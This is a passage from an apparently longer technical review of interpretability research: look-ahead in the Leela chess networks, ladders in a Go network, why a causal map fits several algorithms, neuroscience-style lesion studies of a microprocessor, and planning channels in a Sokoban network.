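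The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the best reply does not make the first move any worse. Either could be true, but the map is still missing the reply, which a chess player calculating the line would have to consider.

#### How the information travels

If activations on h4 affect a knight move to g6, something must carry information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

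A head assigns a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, which determines how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

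This is a very precise result for a network with about 1.5 million such weights, but the connection is this strong in only a minority of puzzles. When the first and second moves end on different squares, the other 4,095 weights matter more than the single one.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When the third move would bring a rook to h4, for instance, they blocked the information that rook heads carry away from h4, except to the rook's current square. The network could still represent the move, but it had lost this route for computing what the rook would attack from h4.

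The test used puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of them, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

#### A probe for the third move

Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the activations reveal what the third move is. They gave the probe the same form as the calculation by which an attention head compares two squares:

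score(y) = (U · h_y) · (V · h_t) + c

Here h_t is the activations on the first move's target square, and h_y is the activations on a candidate square y. The matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. The probe predicts that the third move's target is the candidate with the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square that move starts from.

On puzzles outside its training set, the first probe predicted the right target 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time. The choice of puzzles raised the accuracy, since each has one forced line that Leela solves. An unforced third move would depend on the opponent's reply, so no probe could predict it as well.

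Together, these results make it hard to explain Leela's play in these puzzles unless the network somehow represents the third move. Jenner and colleagues report that the results also hold for Leela's estimate of who will win, which it computes from the same main layers as its move.

However, they keep the claim narrow. They do not describe how the look-ahead works and did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. They chose unusually complex positions, so the results do not show how often Leela uses look-ahead in ordinary play. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. The map also does not show which rule turns the activations on h4 into a higher score for the knight move.

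### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. He sorted puzzles by the squares where the moves end. In a puzzle labelled 11223, for example, the first two moves end on one square, the next two on another, and the fifth on a third.

Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in the 11223 puzzles and hardly any in the 11233 puzzles. Cruz found the same tendency for third moves. A later move has the most influence when the opponent has just captured the player's piece and the player then moves somewhere else, and the least when the player captures the piece the opponent just moved.

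L12H12 follows this pattern too. In some five-move puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's target to the first move's, so its function seems to depend on how the moves fit together rather than on how far ahead they are. It matters most in lines that end in mate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. The pattern has exceptions, including some puzzle types in which L12H12 carries information from the third move when Cruz expected it to come from the fifth.

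Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its target had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. He also had to loosen the filters to collect 2,200 seven-move puzzles, so some may be easier to solve with simple rules.

Another experiment examined how Leela compares lines. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move leads to a nearly forced line. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move, whichever line was patched.

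Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. The result suggests that later moves from two lines can affect the output in the same position, but it doesn't show that the network compares the lines before its final step. The log odds of A depend on the score of B, so if patching B's third move simply lowers B's score, A's odds rise automatically. Cruz also found that L12H12 moves information within each line, with little flow between them, which would fit two independent evaluations. He acknowledges that his methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

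### Ladders in a Go network

Du's earlier study of the Go network Leela Zero reached a different conclusion with similar tools. Leela Zero, which is a different network from the Leela that plays chess, has 40 layers of 256 channels. Each channel is a 19 by 19 grid with one number for every point on the board.

In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with every move and the defender has only one way to escape each time, so the stones form a staircase across the board. When the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, it acts as a ladder breaker and the chain escapes. People usually check for a breaker by following the staircase in their heads, so ladders are a natural place to look for search inside the network.

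Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a breaker. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it, and expressed the effect as a share of the whole gap:

effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

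All three terms are log probabilities of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it reproduced the breaker's full influence.

Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next best channel. On an average board, patching channel 118 would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. Layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the output, so later layers must pick up this information and pass it on. Some late layers instead made the network less confident in a good ladder.

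Information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. On one of Du's boards, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the ladder, and the network's answer appeared about as soon as that information could arrive. Du concludes that the network uses simple heuristics for ladders and does not search internally.

Patching showed that some channels had no causal role in the network's judgement, even though their activations looked like a step-by-step simulation of the ladder. Someone who had only looked at pictures of the activations could easily have reported that the network was simulating the ladder.

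Channel 118 is also not a ladder detector. When Du moved a stone so that the board no longer had a ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely but the channel barely changed. It may only respond to a defender's stone in a certain direction, while other parts of the network detect the ladder.

It is less clear how the channel arises. Du traced it back to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but these reproduced only 31.5% of the breaker's influence, while the whole channel reproduced 79.9%. The study covered ladders running in one direction with a single stone as breaker, although other participants found similar channels for the other directions. The case against internal search is convincing for these simple ladders but does not extend to the rest of Leela Zero's play.

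### Reasoning pathways in Leela

The nodes in the maps so far are squares, heads or channels, each of which can carry several variables at once. Lin and colleagues instead used sparse features as the nodes in their maps of BT4, a larger and newer Leela network than the one in the look-ahead study.

Transcoders supplied the features for the small sub-networks in each layer. For the attention heads, Lin and colleagues used a related method called low-rank sparse attention. Each of its features works like a tiny attention head that carries a single number. Its activation on square i is

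zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where xⱼ holds the activations on square j, w is a list of weights and Aᵢⱼ sets how much flows from j to i. The formula shows which squares a feature draws on as well as where it is active. Each method gives 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active on each square.

Lin and colleagues build a separate map, which they call a reasoning pathway, for each candidate move m:

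1. They remove each active feature by steering with α = −1 and record the change in the probability of m. In the worked example below, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects as nodes.
2. For each pair of these features, they remove the earlier one and record the relative change in the later one's activation.
3. They draw an edge where this change exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation, then group features with related meanings by hand.

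The nodes' names may not describe their features accurately. Lin and colleagues tested some features against rules written in chess terms. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. A feature for mate threats by the opponent's queen fitted its description in 67% of the cases where it was active, but it was active in only 10% of the cases the description covers. The features also leave up to about 40% of the variation in some layers' outputs unexplained, so the nodes leave out part of the computation.

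#### A missed mate in one

BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. Lin and colleagues chose one it gets wrong, the position with the bishop on d3. White's queen can mate by capturing a pawn on h7, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

Part of the pathway for the mating move concerns Black's defence. A black rook on f7 would protect the pawn on h7 if a black knight on g7 weren't in the way. A feature for squares the rook defends is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook did protect the pawn. Four later features on h7, including one for a queen's target square, switched off, and the probability of mate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is good evidence that the network uses the feature the way its name suggests.

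The pathways also suggest that the network missed the mate because of White's own pawn on g2, which has no role in the mate. Lin and colleagues tested this by taking the pawn off the board and, separately, by leaving it there and removing the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
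| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Lin and colleagues explain the effect as excessive caution. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing the pawn feature lowered a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. They suggest that when the queen is protected, the network rates its defence as stable and becomes less sensitive to a forced win. To test this link, they steered the queen-exchange feature down with α = −2, and the probability of mate rose by 3.62 percentage points.

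They tested a second link through a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen. Removing the pawn feature moved this feature's activation from g2 to g7. Copying its g2 activation to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%.

These tests support the first part of the account much better than the second. The pawn on g2 clearly causes the problem. But the pawn feature is in the first layer and does little more than repeat the input, so removing it is almost the same experiment as removing the pawn, and neither experiment shows why the pawn matters.

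Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of mate by about 62 points. The two intermediate links are supposed to explain that effect, but each changed a probability by less than four points. The queen-exchange feature also affects the third move, the queen capture on d7, in the wrong direction. Steering the feature down raised that move's probability by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature nearly eliminated the move. Most of the pawn feature's influence must therefore take some other route, and excessive caution remains a guess at the explanation.

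#### Separate pathways for separate moves

In another position, BT4 sacrifices a knight on g6 to set up mate with a rook on h4, the same moves as in the earlier puzzle. The pathway for this position contains a group of features for rook attacks on h4 and a last-layer feature that carries this information to g6. A different method thus also finds the look-ahead pattern in a second Leela network, although this is a single example.

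Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 7.05%, against 0.17% for randomly chosen features. It was 1.63% when the network rated one move far above the other and 8.39% when the ratings were close. Removing a feature affected later features in its own pathway far more than those in the other pathway.

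They conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. This agrees with the separate flows that Cruz found in L12H12. Some of the separation may come from the geometry of the moves, since the overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

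## Why one causal map fits several algorithms

Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela's activations on h4 affect its preference for a knight move to g6. Their causal map has an arrow between the two, but many different rules could produce that arrow. This is an example of underdetermination, where the same evidence fits two or more incompatible algorithms.

### What the arrows fix and what they leave open

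*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents the variables and rules of an algorithm as a graph without loops, with a function at each node:

value of a node = f(values of the nodes with arrows into it)

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small neural network in the same form, with input X, hidden activations H₁ and H₂, and output Y:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

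An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. For example, setting one unit of H₂ to zero overrides f₂ for that unit, while f₃ computes Y as usual. The network is deterministic, so the same input and intervention always give the same result.

A causal map shows which variables influence which. An arrow from a to c means that changing a changed c in the cases researchers tried. Several algorithms can fit the same map because it doesn't specify the rule by which one variable affects another, what each variable means, the right level of detail, how the network behaves in states it never visited, or the role of variables nobody measured.

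Many rules can share the same arrows. If a unit c is either on or off and has two other such units, a and b, as inputs, there are 16 possible rules for c, because each of the four combinations of a and b can turn it on or off. Ten of these rules use both inputs, so all ten fit a map with one arrow from a to c and one from b to c. For instance, c might be on when both inputs are on, when at least one is, or when exactly one is. With three inputs, 218 rules fit the same three arrows. Researchers could find the rule for such a small unit by trying every combination of inputs, but a unit in a real network can have hundreds of inputs, each of which can take any value.

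The meaning of a variable is a separate problem, because the researcher chooses its name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a network's play depends on a component, but the same drop in performance may fit several accounts of what the component does. For example, channel 118 in Du's Go network carried most of a ladder breaker's influence but was not a ladder detector.

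Researchers also choose a level of detail, such as single units or whole attention heads, before they draw a causal map. Hu and colleagues recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis, since a clear result at one level doesn't show that the network is organised at that level. They cite studies in which the components behind a task changed with training and model size while the algorithm stayed much the same. Maps of those components would therefore differ.

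A causal map also comes from a limited set of positions, whereas an algorithm covers positions nobody has tried. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a system that implements an algorithm must be able to handle an open-ended range of inputs in the same way. A player that has memorised 20 answers doesn't meet this condition, but on those 20 inputs it is indistinguishable from one that calculates them. The paper also notes that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, and that general methods may gradually replace memorised answers during training. A general rule is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong. Danesh and colleagues found that their Pong machine got a perfect score with a fixed sequence of actions.

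Finally, an arrow from a to c may run through a variable missing from the map, and a missing variable can also hide an arrow. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who ablated attention heads and found that later parts of the network partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on both the head and how the rest of the network responds to losing it.

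### Two algorithms for a game with stones

A small game shows how two algorithms can share every measured variable. Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces 4 stones will lose against good play, because any move leaves 1, 2 or 3 stones and the opponent takes them all. The same happens at 8, 12 and all larger multiples of 4, since the opponent can answer a move of k stones by taking 4 − k. From any other number, the winning move leaves a multiple of 4.

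Suppose a network plays this game perfectly and researchers have found three units in it, u₁, u₂ and u₃. Unit uₖ is on exactly when taking k stones is right. If one of the units is on, the network makes the corresponding move, and if all three are off, it takes one stone. With n for the number of stones, the causal map is

n → u₁, u₂, u₃ → move

Algorithm A gets the values of the units by arithmetic:

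r = remainder of n divided by 4
uₖ is on if r = k

Algorithm B works through the positions from 0 upwards and labels each one as won or lost for the player about to move. It then seeks a move to a lost position:

label(0) = lost
label(m) = won if label(m − 1), label(m − 2) or label(m − 3) is lost; otherwise lost
uₖ is on if label(n − k) = lost

(Numbers below 0 have no label and don't count as lost.)

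With 7 stones, A computes 7 = 4 + 3, so r = 3 and u₃ is on. B labels 0 as lost, 1 to 3 as won, 4 as lost, and 5 and 6 as won. Taking 3 stones leaves 4, a lost position, so u₃ is on in B too, and both algorithms take 3.

A and B agree for every n. B's lost positions are exactly the multiples of 4. If n is not a multiple of 4, exactly one of n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 is, and a player reaches it by taking r stones, where r is the remainder. Every uₖ therefore has the same value under A and B, and the same effect on the move because the last step is identical. Researchers could not tell A from B by changing n or by switching the units on and off in any combination.

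The algorithms still differ in an important way, because only B uses look-ahead. It computes with positions that could arise later in the game, while A only does arithmetic on the current position.

To separate them, researchers have to intervene on something that only one of them contains. Suppose they flip B's stored label for 4 from lost to won, just after B has computed it, and let the algorithm continue:

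| Stones left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal label | lost | won | won | won | lost | won | won |
| Label after the flip | lost | won | won | won | won | lost | won |

B now labels position 5 as lost, because every move from it leads to 4, 3 or 2, which B has labelled as won. With 7 stones, B therefore takes 2 to reach position 5. A has no such label, so it still takes 3.

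| Intervention with 7 stones | A takes | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Change the number of stones to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch u₃ off and u₁ on | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the label for 4 | 3 (no such label) | 2 |
| Set the remainder to 1 | 1 | 3 (no such remainder) |

The separating experiment must reach the variables on which the algorithms differ. More data on the variables they share won't help.

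This experiment would be harder than it looks in a real network. B always labels 4 as lost, so a probe for that label would have no examples of "won" to learn from. Activation patching between two games would usually fail too, because the label would be the same in both. Researchers would have to write in a value that never occurs in play, perhaps by working out from other positions how the network represents "won". They would also have to do it at the right moment, because if they flipped the label after B had finished with 5 and 6, B would find no lost position within reach and would take one stone.

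If the network switches to taking 2 stones, this is good evidence for B, because B predicts that particular mistake, while random damage to the network gives no reason to expect it. If the network still takes 3, this is weaker evidence for A, because the researchers might have changed the wrong activations or missed a second copy of the label.

A more detailed map that showed r or the labels would separate A from B, but several algorithms could still fit it. For example, a network could find r by subtracting 4 from n until the result is less than 4, or by reading the last two digits of n in binary. (The number 7 is 111 in binary, and its last two digits, 11, stand for 3.) A map that contains only n, r, the three units and the move would fit both methods.

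*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) reports earlier findings that networks trained on simple arithmetic can implement different algorithms, depending on their initial weights and training settings. Some of these networks implement several at once. A network that ran A and B side by side might keep taking 3 stones after the flip, even though it had computed all of B's labels.

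Neuroscientists have faced a similar choice between explanations. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have maintained this activity by itself, the two might have held redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. Recordings of normal activity would have fitted all three explanations. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. This suggests that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

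### A microprocessor under the methods of neuroscience

In the stone game, the rival algorithms are known in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined what happens when researchers map a system thoroughly without a hypothesis about how it works. They simulated the MOS 6502 chip, transistor by transistor, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation had no controls and was too slow for real play, so the "behaviour" they studied was the start of each game.

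The lesion experiment broke one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and tested whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. The chip has 3,510 of these transistors (the published counts total 3,511).

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 transistors in the second row were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits. A one-bit adder takes two digits and a carry from the previous column:

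sum = 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, otherwise 0
new carry = 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1, otherwise 0

These rules are not specific to any game. A fault in the adder could stop Donkey Kong but not Pitfall simply because Donkey Kong's code needed a sum that the faulty adder got wrong. Jonas and Kording point out that such a result is unlikely to apply to other games.

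The lesions showed real causal effects, but they didn't show that the chip works in a cycle. In each cycle, it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes the contents of its registers (small stores for numbers) or reads from or writes to memory. No single lesion could reveal this, because the cycle depends on thousands of transistors working together.

Even a perfect causal map would not have been enough to explain the chip. The simulation ran on a complete wiring diagram and the known behaviour of each transistor, which together form a complete map at the transistor level. This was sufficient to reproduce everything the chip does, but an automatic analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types without finding the instruction cycle. The map lacked a higher-level description, with variables such as "the number in register A". He and colleagues give a parallel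 from biology, where a full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour.

Two other experiments on the chip show how a causal map can have the wrong meaning for a variable or the wrong arrows. In one, some transistors switched at a rate that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A neuroscientist could easily have called them brightness detectors, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they examined were not directly related to brightness. They suspect the switching rate and brightness were correlated because both varied between stages of the game. Probing a network's internal state carries the same risk of mistaking a correlation for what a variable represents.

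They also tried to infer arrows from recordings alone, by testing whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. Some of the arrows were correct, such as the one from the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. In Pitfall, however, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

J. W. Brown made a similar argument in a 2014 parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few with faulty video output. All of them have damage to the video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video. She makes similar discoveries about the disks and ports, and ends up with a correct map of which parts are necessary for which functions, but she still does not know how the computer works.

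#### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording accept that brains are slower than microprocessors, far more parallel, and the product of evolution rather than a small team of engineers, and they advise caution in generalising. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, which also consist of many interacting parts.

The chip's engineers gave it registers and adders, which are easy to describe once found, but a trained game-playing network may contain nothing so simple. But researchers can choose a network's inputs much more freely. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation or had controlled exactly which code it was running. Jenner and colleagues had something close to this control when they compared chess positions that differed in a single detail.

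Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that the problem comes from removing one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. They then removed its neurons and connections, first one by one and later in combinations.

The most damaging single lesion cut a connection from neuron 0 to itself, but removing neuron 0 entirely, along with all 11 of its connections, had little effect. A plausible explanation is that the neuron sends the wrong signals without this loop, whereas a missing neuron sends none. Removing only whole neurons would have made neuron 0 look unimportant.

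To account for combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag computed a Shapley value for each element. This measure comes from game theory, where it serves to divide a joint payoff fairly among the members of a group:

Shapley value of i = average of (score with i intact − score with i also removed)

The average covers many sets of other elements that have already been removed, chosen using 1,000 random orderings. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, and its importance came mainly from the loop. In a handful of pairs, removing the second element restored performance that removing the first had damaged.

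This criticism of single lesions is fair, and it applies to any causal map drawn by removing one part at a time. But a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's internal mechanism separately, and they traced the most critical contributions to connections through which two nodes inhibit each other and themselves. In the stone game, each of u₁, u₂ and u₃ would have the same Shapley value under A as under B.

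Jonas and Kording call the chip's wiring diagram the crucial first step towards a reliable simulation. They also say the most obvious help could have come from better theories, because they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them. A causal map is more useful once researchers have a specific algorithm to look for.

### When two interpretations count as the same

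Even with a specific algorithm in mind, researchers have to choose a level of detail. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a particular level of abstraction, which is set by the choice of variables. An interpretation whose only variable is the network's output is accurate, as is one that treats every unit as a variable, and so are many in between. A network therefore has no unique interpretation. Sun and Toneva build on a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

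In the stone game, A and B are the same interpretation if the only variables are n, the three units and the move, but different interpretations if the variables also include the remainder or the labels. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two networks play "the same way".

Sun and Toneva propose to compare interpretations through the networks that implement them. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so they estimate the answer with a test called Congruity, which does not require anyone to know what the algorithm is:

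1. Make variants of each of the two networks by changing components that have no effect on the task. The variants should still follow the same algorithm as the original.
2. Take two variants of one network and one variant of the other. Measure how well a linear formula can translate the activations of one into those of another, and check whether the two variants of the same network are the more similar pair.
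3. Repeat this many times, with each network in turn supplying the two variants.
4. Calculate the share p of comparisons in which the variants of the same network were more similar, and from it the score:

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be the closer pair only half the time, so p = 0.5 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, p = 1 and congruity is 0.

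They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

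Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families solve this task with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva are not sure why two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

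These results suggest that the test can detect differences in method that cannot be seen in the outputs. In the stone game, it could compare a trained network with networks built to follow A and others built to follow B. A score near 1 for one group and near 0 for the other would be evidence of which algorithm the trained network follows. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, since four different ways of sorting a list reach 0.43.

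The choice of level also limits what the test can establish. Sun and Toneva define the compression of an interpretation as the largest distance between any two networks that implement it. A vague interpretation fits very different networks, so its compression is high. They prove, under several assumptions about how activations reflect the underlying circuit, that

difference between interpretations ≤ compression of the first + compression of the second + distance between activations + error terms

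If both interpretations are vague, the right-hand side of the formula is large even when the activations are very similar, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. The result also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into variables. If any translation is allowed, almost any circuit can count as implementing almost any algorithm.

In the language-model experiments, researchers made variants by changing components outside the circuit, so they first had to know which components belonged to it. The test therefore still depends on a causal map, and if the map is wrong, the variants might no longer follow the original algorithm.

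## Reading the update rules of a Sokoban network from its weights

The weights contain the rules that a causal map leaves open, but they are hard to read when nobody knows what a unit's inputs mean. The Sokoban network makes this easier than most, because many of its activations turned out to have a plain meaning in the game. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, used this to read part of its planning procedure from the weights. (The paper later took the title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.)

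### A network that does better with more time

Each standard level has four boxes, four targets and a border of walls around an 8 by 8 playing area. Sokoban belongs to a class of problems called PSPACE-complete, and no known method of solving it stays fast as levels grow.

The network's three recurrent layers run three times per move, and researchers call each run a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for each square of the level. The layer keeps two sets of these grids: a visible state h, which other layers receive, and a cell state c, which stays inside the layer.

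The first sign of planning was behavioural. The network solved more levels when Guez and colleagues showed it the opening position several times before its first move counted. In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for their 2024 study, six of these repeats, called thinking steps, raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%. The gain was larger on hard levels (42.8% to 49.7%) and tiny on easy ones, where the network already solved 99.3%. Beyond 16 thinking steps, performance dropped slightly.

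Part of the gain comes from not putting the first box on a target too soon, which can block the other boxes in some levels. The network placed that box about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps, but not when it had six.

The network also often gains time to plan by walking in circles before it starts to push boxes. The plan that probes decode from its activations changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it replaced some of the circling with standing still, but the total time spent on the two stayed the same.

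The benefit of extra thinking steps would make sense if the network were searching, but any procedure that improves an answer over several passes would also benefit from more time. The benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine.

### Probes for the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the network's plan. They trained their own copy of the network and asked, for every square, in which direction the player will next push a box off it and from which direction the player will next step onto it. Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The correct answers depend on what the network does later, so researchers can only fill them in once the level is over.

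Their linear probes used only the 32 cell-state values that one layer holds at one square, so each had 5 × 32 = 160 weights. They did far better than probes trained on the raw level. Adding the eight neighbouring squares considerably improved the raw-level probes but hardly helped the cell-state probes. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

The decoded answers, drawn on the board as arrows, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at once. Sometimes a longer route that worked replaced a short but impossible one. When the network had five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

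To find out whether the network uses these arrows, they built levels with a short and a long route, 200 in which the player had a choice of route and 200 in which a box did. They then changed the cell state g at selected squares by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + w

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

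| Layer | Player takes long route | Random vector | Box takes long route | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan clearly affects the network's moves, although the evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. Across the first 50 million training steps, versions of the network whose plans were easier to decode also gained more from thinking steps.

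Bush and colleagues conclude that the network does something like a bidirectional search, working from both ends of the problem and extending many branches in parallel. They say a planner must form plans, evaluate their consequences and act on them. The probes and interventions support the claim that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them comes from examples in which a bad route turned into a better one, but a simple rule that erases arrows leading into walls might produce the same change.

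The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues applied similar probes to hard levels. The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their interventions changed the activations h only as much as was necessary to raise the probe's score for an answer to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here p is the probe's list of weights for that answer. If the score h · p is already above α, nothing changes. Otherwise, the new score is α.

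On average, 49.3% of these interventions sent a box in the intended direction. Many of the failures were on pushes that would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it could never leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. For the probe of the player's movements, the figure was only 20.7%. The player's route seems to follow from the plan for the boxes, so changing the route alone has little effect.

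They reached the opposite conclusion about search, though with low confidence. They found no sign that the network generates several plans and picks the one with the highest value, and a probe failed to find a value for each plan. The two groups had decoded much the same plan from two networks of the same design but disagreed about the algorithm that produces it. Settling the disagreement required finding the rule that turns the arrows at one tick into the arrows at the next.

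### From probes to single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues found the clue that made the weights readable by training a sparse autoencoder on the network's last layer. The autoencoder had features for the four possible moves, but four of the layer's own channels represented the moves better. For the move "up", the channel had an F1 score of 91.7%, the same as a linear probe, while the autoencoder's feature reached 84.1%.

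In the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the visible state by hand. Most had a recognisable meaning:

| Group | What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Player movement | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of several directions | 29 |
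| Next move, local | The next move, on the player's square | 4 |
| Next move, pooled | The next move, on all squares | 4 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, which hold the plan. If the "right" channel for boxes is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. Reading the channels takes some correction, because a few use negative values where others use positive ones, and many grids are offset from the level by one or two squares.

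To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear formula. For box-movement channels, predictions based only on the objects on the board had a correlation of 21% with the true activations. Adding the future moves raised it to 66%. These channels therefore carry information about future moves, although the formula still doesn't fully predict their activations.

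The network uses short-term and long-term channels to handle two boxes crossing the same square at different times, for example one going right and the next going down, which would be difficult with a single grid per direction. Short-term channels are best at predicting the next ten steps, and long-term channels are better further ahead. In the example, the later push down first appears only in a long-term channel, because the active short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down". Once the first box has moved on, the suppression ends and the value passes from the long-term to the short-term channel.

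### How a plan grows

With names for the channels, the weights between them become readable. At every tick, each layer computes four values, called gates, for every channel and square:

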